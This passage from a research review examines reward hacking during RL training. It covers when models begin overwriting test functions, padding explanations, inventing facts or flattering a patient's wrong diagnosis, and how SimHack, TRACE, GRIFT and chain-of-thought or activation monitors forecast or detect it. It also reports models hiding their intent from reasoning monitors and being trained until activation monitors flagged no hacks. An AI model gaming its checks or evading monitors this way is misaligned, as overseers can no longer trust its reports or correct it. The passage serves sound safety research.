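| Exact score | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
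| Checks only recall | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the stated decision is right | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.351 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Can't distinguish some similar features | 0.036 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
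| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency check, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall check led to the same padding.

The outcome-only check, which looks only at the stated decision, failed because it was too easy to satisfy. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so all eight responses in a group usually got full marks, which made every advantage zero. The model received no learning signal on 137 of the 150 steps.

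Random misreading also harmed the model here, and at the two higher rates it ended up worse than it started. These rates are not comparable with the noise rates above because they apply to each feature separately. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, about 80% of explanations contain at least one error. The score also combines the features non-linearly, so random errors do more than shrink the difference between good and bad explanations, which is all they do when the reward is 0 or 1.

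### Can an audit predict the damage?

Selection error is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two responses with different true scores, counting a tie as half an error. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. GRPO compares responses within a group, so a verifier that scores every response 0.2 too low does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The outdated rules gave scores far below the true ones, but they ranked explanations well and the model still improved.

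Arunkumar and colleagues calculated selection error from prepared test explanations. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. For their original runs, a simple formula fitted the results well:

damage ≈ b × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

Damage is how far the final true score fell below the average with exact rewards. The formula's constant b was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, close to the actual damage of 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual 0.158. The researchers fitted the formula after these runs, so the close match in the first does not count as a successful forecast.

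The audit did correctly predict the result with the language-model judge. The judge's selection error was low, and the model trained with it did about as well as with exact rewards. The researchers had informally expected the model to exploit this judge, which gave high scores at the start of training.

They then repeated the experiment with different training software and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency check again caused damage in all ten comparisons, though the damage was clear in only seven, and the recall check was worse. The outdated rules and the merged features were still nearly harmless. Verifiers that scored too high again did more damage for the same selection error, though how much more was very uncertain.

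The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency check caused average damage of 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. In the first repetition, the formula predicted damage of 0.311, but the actual damage was 0.084. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trainable weights did not explain the gap. More training did not necessarily increase the damage. When the researchers extended a Phi run from 150 to 300 steps, the padding grew but the damage remained indistinguishable from zero. But giving Phi more preparation before reinforcement learning produced clear damage of 0.087 within 150 steps.

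The audit also gave similar readings on 14 real access policies, but training on them couldn't test the audit's predictions. The task was so easy that even the exact reward gave no signal on 85 of 150 steps.

Zhang's audit of programming tests had a similar limit. It sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set of tests. These counts predicted fairly well which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but not whether those false positives would harm the model.

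Egashira and colleagues are more pessimistic about prediction because their one-sided tolerance started with fewer errors but ended with worse results. The two groups probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Egashira and colleagues looked at errors on the model's own early responses, while Arunkumar and colleagues included explanations that cited every feature, which exposed the weakness before the model had learned to exploit it. An audit like theirs can reveal only the exploits its designers think to include.

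## How many training steps pass before hacking takes over?

Limiting training can prevent hacking only if the run ends before hacking takes over. To choose a limit, a team needs to know roughly when that happens and how much the timing varies. In the experiments that measure this, hacking took over as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, and in some runs it never did.

### Where to draw the line

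Onset is the step at which hacking becomes common, but researchers define "common" differently. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the first step at which at least half of all rollouts are hacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) counts a model as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers or accuracy falls below half its starting level. If 40% of rollouts are hacks, 35% are correct and 25% are neither, the model is hacking by the second definition but not the first.

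The two groups also count different things as hacks, although both study models that can overwrite their own tests. Deng and colleagues include failed attempts and even correct programs that come with rigged tests, while Wong and colleagues put those correct programs in a separate category.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, count hacking as having started only when the training reward exceeds a cleaner measure of quality by some margin and the exploit also appears in a large share of the top-scoring responses. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds on each run and used the step that came up most often. In one run, the estimated onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, so a limit of 400 steps would have come either well after the onset or before it, depending on the thresholds.

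### Overwriting the tests

Wong and colleagues' main environment uses medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. It doesn't include the function's code or mention that the model can replace the function. But if the model's code defines a function with that name, Python runs the model's version instead of the real one.

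A program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, so a successful hack earns the same 3.5 points as a correct solution. The simplest hack is a test function that does nothing, so it never reports a failure. Other hacks print the results without checking them, or check only the easy examples in the problem statement.

In the team's first runs with this environment, which lasted 200 steps, Qwen3-4B learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps. Each step used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, and the training set had 992 problems, so an epoch took 62 steps. Hacking therefore emerged after about 1.3 to 1.6 epochs, or 20,000 to 26,000 responses. A one-epoch limit would have ended training shortly before hacking usually emerged, but a two-epoch limit would have been too late. By the end, the trained models hacked about 79% of the time on new problems. In another 14% of cases,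 they solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway.

Before training, 0.09% of the model's responses were hacks or attempted hacks. At 256 responses per step, that is about one every four steps, or 18 by step 80 even if the rate had stayed the same. Some of those attempts would have failed, but most of the 80-step delay was probably the time training took to make a rare behaviour common, rather than the time needed to discover the exploit.

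In the newer study, which tests monitors that penalise hacking, Wong and colleagues extended training to 400 steps (about 6.5 epochs) and repeated each experiment ten times. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in hacking. On an easier problem set of the same size, where the model's starting accuracy was 49% instead of 20%, only six of the ten runs ended in hacking, and it began about 70 steps later on average, a little over one epoch. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps changed the final results little. Wong and colleagues suggest that easier problems produce more correct answers, which compete with the hacks for reinforcement.

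The pattern differed on other tasks with the same model and training settings. In one, the model writes short biographies and earns points for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counting double. It learned to invent facts so early that the researchers ended those runs at 200 steps. In another, it answers patients' questions and gets half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Some responses already did this before training, and the behavior increased gradually, so there was no sharp onset before which training could be stopped.

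### The same training from a different start

In Countdown-Code, the number game in which a model can edit its own test, the timing of hacking depended heavily on training before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight released models on 4,000 problems for five epochs with a batch size of 32, and only two learned to hack. After the fine-tuning on data with 1.2% hacks, several of the others learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. If the batch size counts problems, an epoch is 125 steps, so a one-epoch limit would not have prevented hacking in those models.

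The researchers also varied the share of hacks in the fine-tuning set while keeping its size at 2,000 examples. All three small models they tested began to hack sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only the timing, and the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% in every case. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% when the share was 5%, and at roughly 45% to 52% when it was higher.

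The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on the original set of about 15,600 examples, which contained some 187 hacks. The same model reached 80% after training on a set of 2,000 examples with only 100 hacks. Changing the fine-tuning data could therefore considerably shift when hacking takes over, even if the reinforcement learning stays the same.

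### Which bias the judge has

Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward and recorded when the model began to exploit each one. In their environment, CHERRL, a language model grades responses against a list of criteria, which is a looser test than a strict verifier. A second judge checks only for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for the response itself, and adds 0.5 to the reward if that feature is present. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see when the model starts to earn the bonus at the expense of quality.

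They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on each of two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The instruction dataset gave these results:

| Feature that earns the bonus | Onset | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
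| Blessing phrases | Not observed | – | – |

On the health questions, the model began exploiting three of the biases at steps 68, 91 and 460, but never exploited the format bias.

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tends to accompany good work during the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful responses / odds of the feature in unsuccessful ones

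If the feature appears in 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and their ratio is 2.25. Even without the bonus, rewarding good responses makes the feature more common when the ratio is above 1 and less common when it is below 1. The ratio resembles the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues used to explain why some phrases spread with correct answers.

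In the six runs with hacking, it generally began later when the odds ratio was lower. This evidence is limited because each combination of dataset and bias had only one run, and onset can vary a great deal between runs with identical settings.

Once hacking began, the exploit became at least 40% more frequent over the next 100 steps in every case but one. The exception was the format bias, probably because the format was hard to produce. When asked for it directly, the untrained model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

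### Forecasting the onset

Deng and colleagues collected the most extensive data on when hacking begins, from 325 runs with more than 19.3 million rollouts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems. They compared 33 training recipes, which differed in things like the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. In most runs, the model could overwrite the tests, as in Wong and colleagues' environment. In the other 20 runs, the verifier accepted any program that passed the few examples shown in the prompt.

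The starting rate of hacking was a poor predictor of how soon hacking took over. A model that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach the halfway mark than one that hacked less, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training recipes. When the verifier checked only the visible examples, programs that happened to pass despite ordinary mistakes were fairly common at first, and programs with memorised answers were much rarer. The programs with memorised answers still took over, probably because copying the examples works on every problem.

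Their simulator, also called SimHack, predicts onset without training the model in question. For each training problem it stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack or anything else. The starting values come from sampling the untrained model. At each simulated step, the program takes the problems that the recipe schedules, draws random outcomes from these probabilities and gives each outcome an advantage, much as GRPO would. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the batch. In simplified form, the update is

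new probabilities ∝ α × current probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues estimate these influences from a few real runs. They then repeat the simulation 100 times for each new recipe, which gives a range of likely onsets instead of a single step.

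For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter one. They had ten real runs of each recipe to compare with. As a rival forecast, they used five of those runs to predict the other five. The table shows the error in the predicted median onset and a separate loss for the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking:

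| Recipe | Median error, SimHack | Median error, five real runs | Early-onset loss, SimHack | Early-onset loss, five real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% | 15.6% | 10.5% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% | 14.9% | 27.6% |
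| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% | 14.4% | 3.8% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% | 7.9% | 8.3% |

SimHack's average error of 11.3% is less than half that of the five real runs. It also ranked the recipes from earliest to latest onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 (1 is a perfect ranking). Deng and colleagues record the last step of training as the onset for runs that never reach the threshold. This is easy to predict if no run hacks, which probably explains the zeros in the top row. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error rises to 12.9%.

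For setting time limits, the error of the real runs matters more than SimHack's success. A team that had already trained the same model five times with the same recipe would still have misjudged the median onset of hacking in the next five runs by about 24% on average. A single pilot run would presumably be even less reliable.

A cautious team would base its training limit on the early onsets rather than the median, since half of all runs would have started hacking by the median. SimHack has almost no advantage over five real runs in predicting these early onsets. The loss in the table penalises overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates, so predicting a 20th percentile 10% too late gives a loss of 8%, and predicting it 10% too early gives a loss of 2%. SimHack's loss averaged 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the five real runs, and SimHack did worse on three of the eight recipes.

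The method takes fairly little compute if a team wants to compare many recipes. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. These figures exclude the compute for generating 1,024 responses per problem, about a million in all, to estimate the larger model's starting probabilities. The forecasts apply only to the same pool of problems and to an exploit that researchers already know how to detect.

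### Rollouts and the order of problems

Hacking began earlier with more rollouts per problem. Deng and colleagues explain that a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack, which training can then reinforce. At the 0.09% starting rate from the first LeetCode runs, a step of 256 independent responses would have about a 21% chance of containing at least one hack or attempt. With 64 rollouts per problem instead of 16, the step has 1,024 responses and the chance rises to about 60%. A step limit that is safe with one number of rollouts may therefore be too high with another, even though both runs go through the same number of problems.

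Sorting problems from easiest to hardest, a common practice, also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems delayed hacking, because they replaced hard problems with easier ones, whereas sorting only moves the hard ones to the end. The model then goes through a long stretch with few correct answers, when little else is rewarded besides any hacks it has discovered.

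Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to pick four problem orders from those they had designed by hand to delay hacking, then trained real models with them. Hacking took over 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The comparison somewhat favors the designed orders, because the ordinary ones included the order that starts with the easiest problems. All eight orders used the same problems and left the loophole open, so the gain was extra time before hacking. A training limit could use that time only if the team knew roughly how long it was.

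### Hacks too rare to observe

Most of these measurements begin when hacks are common enough to count. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate a model's tendency to hack when hacks are still too rare to observe. The researchers generated 1,200 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, then fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20b on some of the exploits and saved checkpoints during training.

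Their method, importance sampling, makes rare events frequent and then corrects for having done so. They trained a copy of the model, the donor, to write exploits without any reasoning. They then let the donor reason, took the opening words of its reasoning and had the original model continue from there. Each resulting exploit counts in proportion to

probability of the opening under the original model / probability of the opening under the donor

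If the donor writes a certain opening once in 10 responses and the original model would write it once in 10,000, an exploit that follows that opening counts as 0.001 of an exploit. The average of these values over all attempts, including the failures, estimates how often the original model would hack without help.

The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. By checkpoint 44, the estimate was 1.2% and the sampled rate was 6.6%. Some later estimates exceeded 100%, which shows how noisy the method is.

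EleutherAI attributed the early errors to how the first exploits arose. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits followed reasoning that contained no word like "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. The early exploits looked accidental, so openings about cheating did not match how they usually arose.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. From the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the kinds of exploit whose rate would later exceed 10% from those whose rate would not. However, there were only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the trend would give advance warning in an RLVR run.

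### A change without an exploit

A model can also become more inclined to seek high scores from its grader before it finds anything to exploit. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's behaviour looks the same, so counting hacks will not reveal the change. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in checkpoints from one OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training.

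Researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. At an earlier checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

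The preference for the grader also grew on average across 14 coding evaluations in which the grader and another authority supposedly favoured different styles of code. Preferences between two non-grader authorities changed comparatively little, so a general increase in obedience is an unlikely explanation. But the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the checkpoints came from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect.

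The difference between o3 and Olmo could come from the amount of training, the variety of tasks or something else. Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's framework for measuring what makes a trait spread, could help to separate these causes. Teun van der Weij and colleagues have tested it on several models and training set-ups. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If real training works the same way, two runs of equal length could differ greatly in how much they encourage reward-seeking.

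## Can hacking be detected while training is running?

Hacking starts at such different points in different runs that any fixed limit on training is partly a guess. A team could instead watch the run and stop it when hacking appears, but ordinary training logs can't show when that happens. Moya and colleagues prove that it's impossible to tell from a verifier's verdicts alone whether any accepted answers are wrong, so a detector needs information from another source.

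### Different worlds, identical records

Suppose a problem asks the model to round 2.5 to a whole number, and the verifier accepts both 2 and 3. Whether either answer is a hack depends on what the designer wants:

| The designer wants the model to | Is 2 correct? | Is 3 correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Use either rounding rule | Yes | Yes |
| Round halves up | No | Yes |
| Round halves to the nearest even number | Yes | No |

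If we train the same model in each of these three worlds with the same random draws, then at the first step the model gives the same answers, the verifier returns the same rewards, and the weights change in the same way. Every later step therefore also starts from identical models, so the training records are identical, even if they include every response, probability, weight and gradient.

An alarm that depends only on the record behaves the same way in all three worlds, so it either raises a false alarm in the first, where there are no hacks, or misses the hacks in the second. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the alarm would still go off with the same probability whether or not there are hacks.

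Even if a team knows that hacks exist, it can't tell from the record which answers are hacks. The second and third worlds both contain hacks, but any guess about whether 2 is correct will be wrong in one of them. An update that makes 2 less common would remove hacks in the second world but correct answers in the third. Moya and colleagues conclude that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. This also applies to a KL penalty.

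The proofs assume that the verifier and the mix of problems stay fixed, that the verifier rejects no correct answers, and that training receives no other evidence about correctness. Allowing false negatives would not make guaranteed detection possible, because it only adds possible worlds. The results rule out a guarantee that holds in every world, but a detector can still succeed on a particular task. For example, anyone who knows which rounding rule the designer prefers can rule out the other two worlds.

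Detectors differ mainly in the outside knowledge they use:

| Method | Outside knowledge | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading a sample | A better judge's opinion of each answer | Rare hacks and errors that fool the judge |
| Reading the reasoning | What the task is meant to require | Hacks that the model doesn't mention |
| Forcing early answers | An assumption that hacking takes less work | Hacks that take as much work as a solution |
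| Gradients or activations | Examples labelled as hacks or honest work | Hacks unlike the examples |
| Optimising a prompt | A reader's idea of acceptable instructions | Habits the model already has |
| Auditing the verifier | Answers known to be right or wrong | Flaws that nobody thinks to test |

The renaming test that Helff and colleagues used on the train puzzles also fits this pattern, because it relies on knowing that a train's name should not matter.

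### Regrading a sample

The most direct method is to give a random sample of accepted responses to a better judge, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The share the judge rejects estimates the hacked share, and the team doesn't need to know in advance what the exploit looks like.

Sampling keeps the cost down. In a run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts each, regrading everything would take 102,400 judgments. Regrading 100 accepted responses every 20 steps would take 2,000. But a small sample can easily contain no hacks. The chance that it contains at least one is

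1 − (1 − hacked share)^(number of responses checked)

A sample of 100 responses has about a 63% chance of including at least one hack if 1% of responses are hacked, but only about a 10% chance if 0.1% are. At the lower rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3,000 responses. Sampling is therefore much better at catching hacking once it is widespread than when it first appears.

A check that finds no hacking also needs caution, because it can miss rare cases. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), one of the researchers checked 177 model outputs by hand, including 101 that the verifier had accepted, and found no evidence of hacking. Even if all 101 were correct, up to about 3% of the outputs the verifier accepts in general could still be hacked.

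Reading too few responses at each step also makes it hard to tell when hacking began. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment, tested monitors that read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. If one response in ten contains the exploit, three random responses will all be free of it 73% of the time.

The judge's own mistakes are harder to deal with, because a larger sample doesn't remove them. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. They also cite evidence that judges tend to make the same mistakes, so that nine frontier models were worth only about two independent votes. In an exploratory test on short Python tasks, Zhang found that two frontier models were poor at recognising when their own programs had passed the tests but were wrong.

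Judges may also notice a problem without calling it a hack. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that language-model judges often dismissed degenerate programs as poor engineering. False alarms were less of a problem, as only 3.5% of harmless runs were unanimously judged to be hacking.

A list of known hacks goes out of date as the model improves. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which trained coding agents, therefore added newly recurring exploits to its monitor before each round of training.

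### Reading the model's reasoning

A hack may be easier to spot in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In 2025, Baker and colleagues had a second language model read this reasoning for signs of cheating, which caught more hacks than monitoring the first model's actions and outputs alone. But when they used the second model's verdicts in the reward, the first model learned under strong training pressure to keep hacking while hiding its intent.

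Leaving the monitor out of the reward avoids that pressure but doesn't ensure that the reasoning stays informative. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked for a fair comparison of two responses but rewarded choosing the one from Gemini. The third asked for correct code but rewarded programs that passed some tests but not all.

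By the end of training, the models hacked at least 93% of the time on the first two tasks and at least 59% on the third. A monitor that knew the intended task and read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. With the word limit, the models reasoned about staying within it and then wrote up to three times that length. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained useful evidence, such as a draft of the program.

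These rewards were unusually perverse, since few real test suites reward failure. However, detection remained poor for two of the three models even when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt so that the reward no longer contradicted the prompt.

They then tried to make the reasoning more revealing. They showed a language model responses that had earned different rewards and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They kept whichever of eight descriptions most increased an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. In a new training run, they included this description in the prompt for half of the rollouts, but removed it from those prompts when updating the model. The model learned to mention the real aim even without the description, writing, for example, "We need to produce buggy solution".

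The monitor's catch rate rose to 85%, but it also raised more false alarms on models trained with the correct reward, especially in the comparison task. The method needs a second training run and does little to prevent hacking. The models still hacked 79% of the time, compared with 87% before.

False alarms matter most when hacks are rare. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested monitors on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, with each monitor set to flag 2% of honest passes. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of one model's hacks on one set of tasks without seeing that model's reasoning. With the same rates, a monitor checking 10,000 passing responses, 100 of them hacks, would catch 86 hacks but also flag 198 honest responses, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. The same monitor caught only 61% of the hacks by models trained to have a particular character, mostly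 because those models hacked on different tasks.

### Forcing the model to answer early

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduced TRACE, a method for detecting hacks that a model's reasoning doesn't reveal. They assume that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem, so TRACE measures how much of its reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward.

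TRACE cuts off a finished response's reasoning at several points. At each cut, it makes the model answer immediately and has the verifier score the answer. For mathematics, it samples five answers per cut and averages their rewards. For code, it samples one program, and the reward is the share of tests the program passes, or full marks if the program exploits a flaw in the verifier. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept.

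Here is an invented example with five cuts:

| Response | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The second model could have answered almost immediately, even if its reasoning looks long and careful. TRACE flags a response that scores above the starting model's average.

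The calculation uses only the model and the verifier, so the scores would be the same in all three rounding worlds. TRACE can detect hacking only because it also assumes that hacks take less work and that the starting model doesn't hack.

The researchers tested four planted loopholes, two in mathematics and two in programming. In one mathematics loophole, the prompt leaked the answer disguised as a problem number; in the other, the verifier accepted any negative number. In one programming loophole, the prompt contained a solution along with an instruction not to cheat; in the other, the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else". To find the true hacks, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or closed the gap in the verifier, then checked which responses no longer passed.

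The comparison used F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of hacks caught. TRACE improved on a 72-billion-parameter reasoning monitor by more than 65% in mathematics and on a 32-billion-parameter one by more than 30% in code. In one test with leaked solutions, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

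The negative-number loophole shows why reading the text can fail. The models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. The monitor detected almost nothing unusual, but when TRACE forced the models to answer early, their answers were already negative. Two simpler signals, reasoning length and distance from the starting model, changed in much the same way whether or not the model was hacking.

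Easy problems can cause false alarms, because a model may know the answer early and keep writing, which gives an honest response a high score. If training makes the model wordier, scores can rise for all responses. The researchers suggest measuring this rise on problems known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold, but they haven't tested the correction. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the answer without relying on its reasoning.

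TRACE can also miss hacks. If the starting model already exploits the loophole, the threshold will be too high. One small model learned to skip its reasoning entirely, so TRACE had none to cut. TRACE probably wouldn't flag a program that passes because the tests have gaps, since writing it can take as much work as writing a correct one.

Reasoning monitors are better at catching hacks that require the model to work something out. When the leaked answer was an expression, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model took longer to learn the exploit. It then had to write out the calculation, where the monitor could read it.

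### Signals inside the model

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRACE is less reliable before hacking becomes widespread. On math problems with leaked answers, hacking became dominant around step 20. In the early steps, TRACE's F1 score was at most 0.53, and a reasoning monitor's was at most 0.43.

Their alternative, GRIFT, calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make each response more likely. It compresses this gradient into a short list of numbers and sorts the responses into two groups with similar gradients. An expert (a language model in these tests) then inspects 16 responses from each group to decide which group contains the hacks. On code and logic puzzles, GRIFT's F1 was about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE. It did worse once hacks exceeded 90% of responses, because the sorting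 method tends to produce groups of similar size. This is a minor drawback for early warning, when hacks are still rare.

Other detectors use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a classifier trained on activations from a model fine-tuned to hack and from a matching control model. The classifier can estimate the probability of a hack before the response is finished.

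Such detectors can also fail silently if training works against them. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested activation monitors on a fixed set of 278 hacks and 275 honest responses. Two kinds of monitor still flagged nearly all the hacks after researchers had used them to adjust the reward. But when researchers trained the model directly to lower a monitor's score, by step 720 that monitor flagged none of the same texts, including the 278 hacks. This happened with all four kinds of monitor, in all three repetitions.

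### Turning the exploit into instructions

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) look for exploits by changing a model's instructions instead of its weights. They use an existing method called GEPA, which starts with one set of instructions and has the model attempt a batch of tasks. A second, stronger model reads the responses and rewards, then rewrites the instructions. If the new version earns more reward on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool of versions it can pick from to improve further. When a hack earns the most reward, the highest-scoring instructions often describe it in plain language.

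This was tried in three environments. One rewarded wrong answers to multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at them. Another rewarded agreement with delusional ideas, but only for users who trusted AI. In the third, the model built a chain of words and criticised its own work, but a grader gave higher marks if it didn't point out its mistakes. When hacking was frequent, the optimised instructions described it more consistently than the reasoning of models that had learned it through reinforcement learning did.

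The rewriting models tended not to suggest hacks, so the prompts in most experiments explicitly asked for them. The advantage seems to hold without this request. Reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many responses from the model as prompt optimisation did, so prompt optimisation could be a way to search an environment for exploits with fairly little compute before a long run. Once a run has started, the rewriting model can also try to describe the trained model's strategy from its responses.

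Instructions that look harmless don't prove that the environment is safe. In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much as reinforcement learning, so the search may miss exploits that training would find. Instructions also don't have to mention a hack that the model already commits by default, and some produced hacking indirectly. The study covered only one model and simple hacks that require no reasoning. For complicated coding exploits, Biddulph and Carroll don't expect the instructions to be any clearer than the model's own reasoning.

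### Testing the verifier before training

A team can also look for flaws in the verifier before the model can exploit them. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four mathematics verifiers by changing reference answers in ways that should not affect the verdict. For example, if the answer is 1/2, a verifier that rejects 1/2 followed by a full stop has made an error. This method, called metamorphic testing, needs no human or model to judge the answers.

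In the audit of checker settings that Gupta and Joshi cite, Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Most errors were trivial. In one verifier, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent answers.

These figures measure false negatives, so a verifier can do well on them and still be hackable. One of the four verifiers accepted every equivalent answer on which it returned a verdict, but it was also the only one with the off-by-one flaw for large numbers. Xin found this flaw by testing a smaller set of changes that made the answers wrong. The audit involved no training, so it doesn't show whether a model would exploit the flaw.

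Searching for false positives is more relevant to hacking. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. The search covers mathematics, code and calls to software tools. Comparing a lenient verifier with a stricter one helps narrow the search, because answers that only the lenient one accepts are the most suspicious.

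An agent may reach the right final result even if it has done damage along the way. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests whether verifiers detect such damage by making unwanted changes in the simulated environment. In AppWorld, these tests exposed duplicate entries. The paper also cites an audit in which the verifiers of MathConstruct, a set of problems that require mathematical constructions, accepted all 127 invalid constructions tried.

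These tests, like Arunkumar and colleagues' audit of selection error, use a fixed set of answers, whereas a model in training keeps producing new ones. Gupta and Joshi warn that error rates measured on fixed answers may therefore understate how many exploitable mistakes a verifier makes. Nobody has yet measured how large the undercount is during training.

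## What do extra passes over the same problems do?

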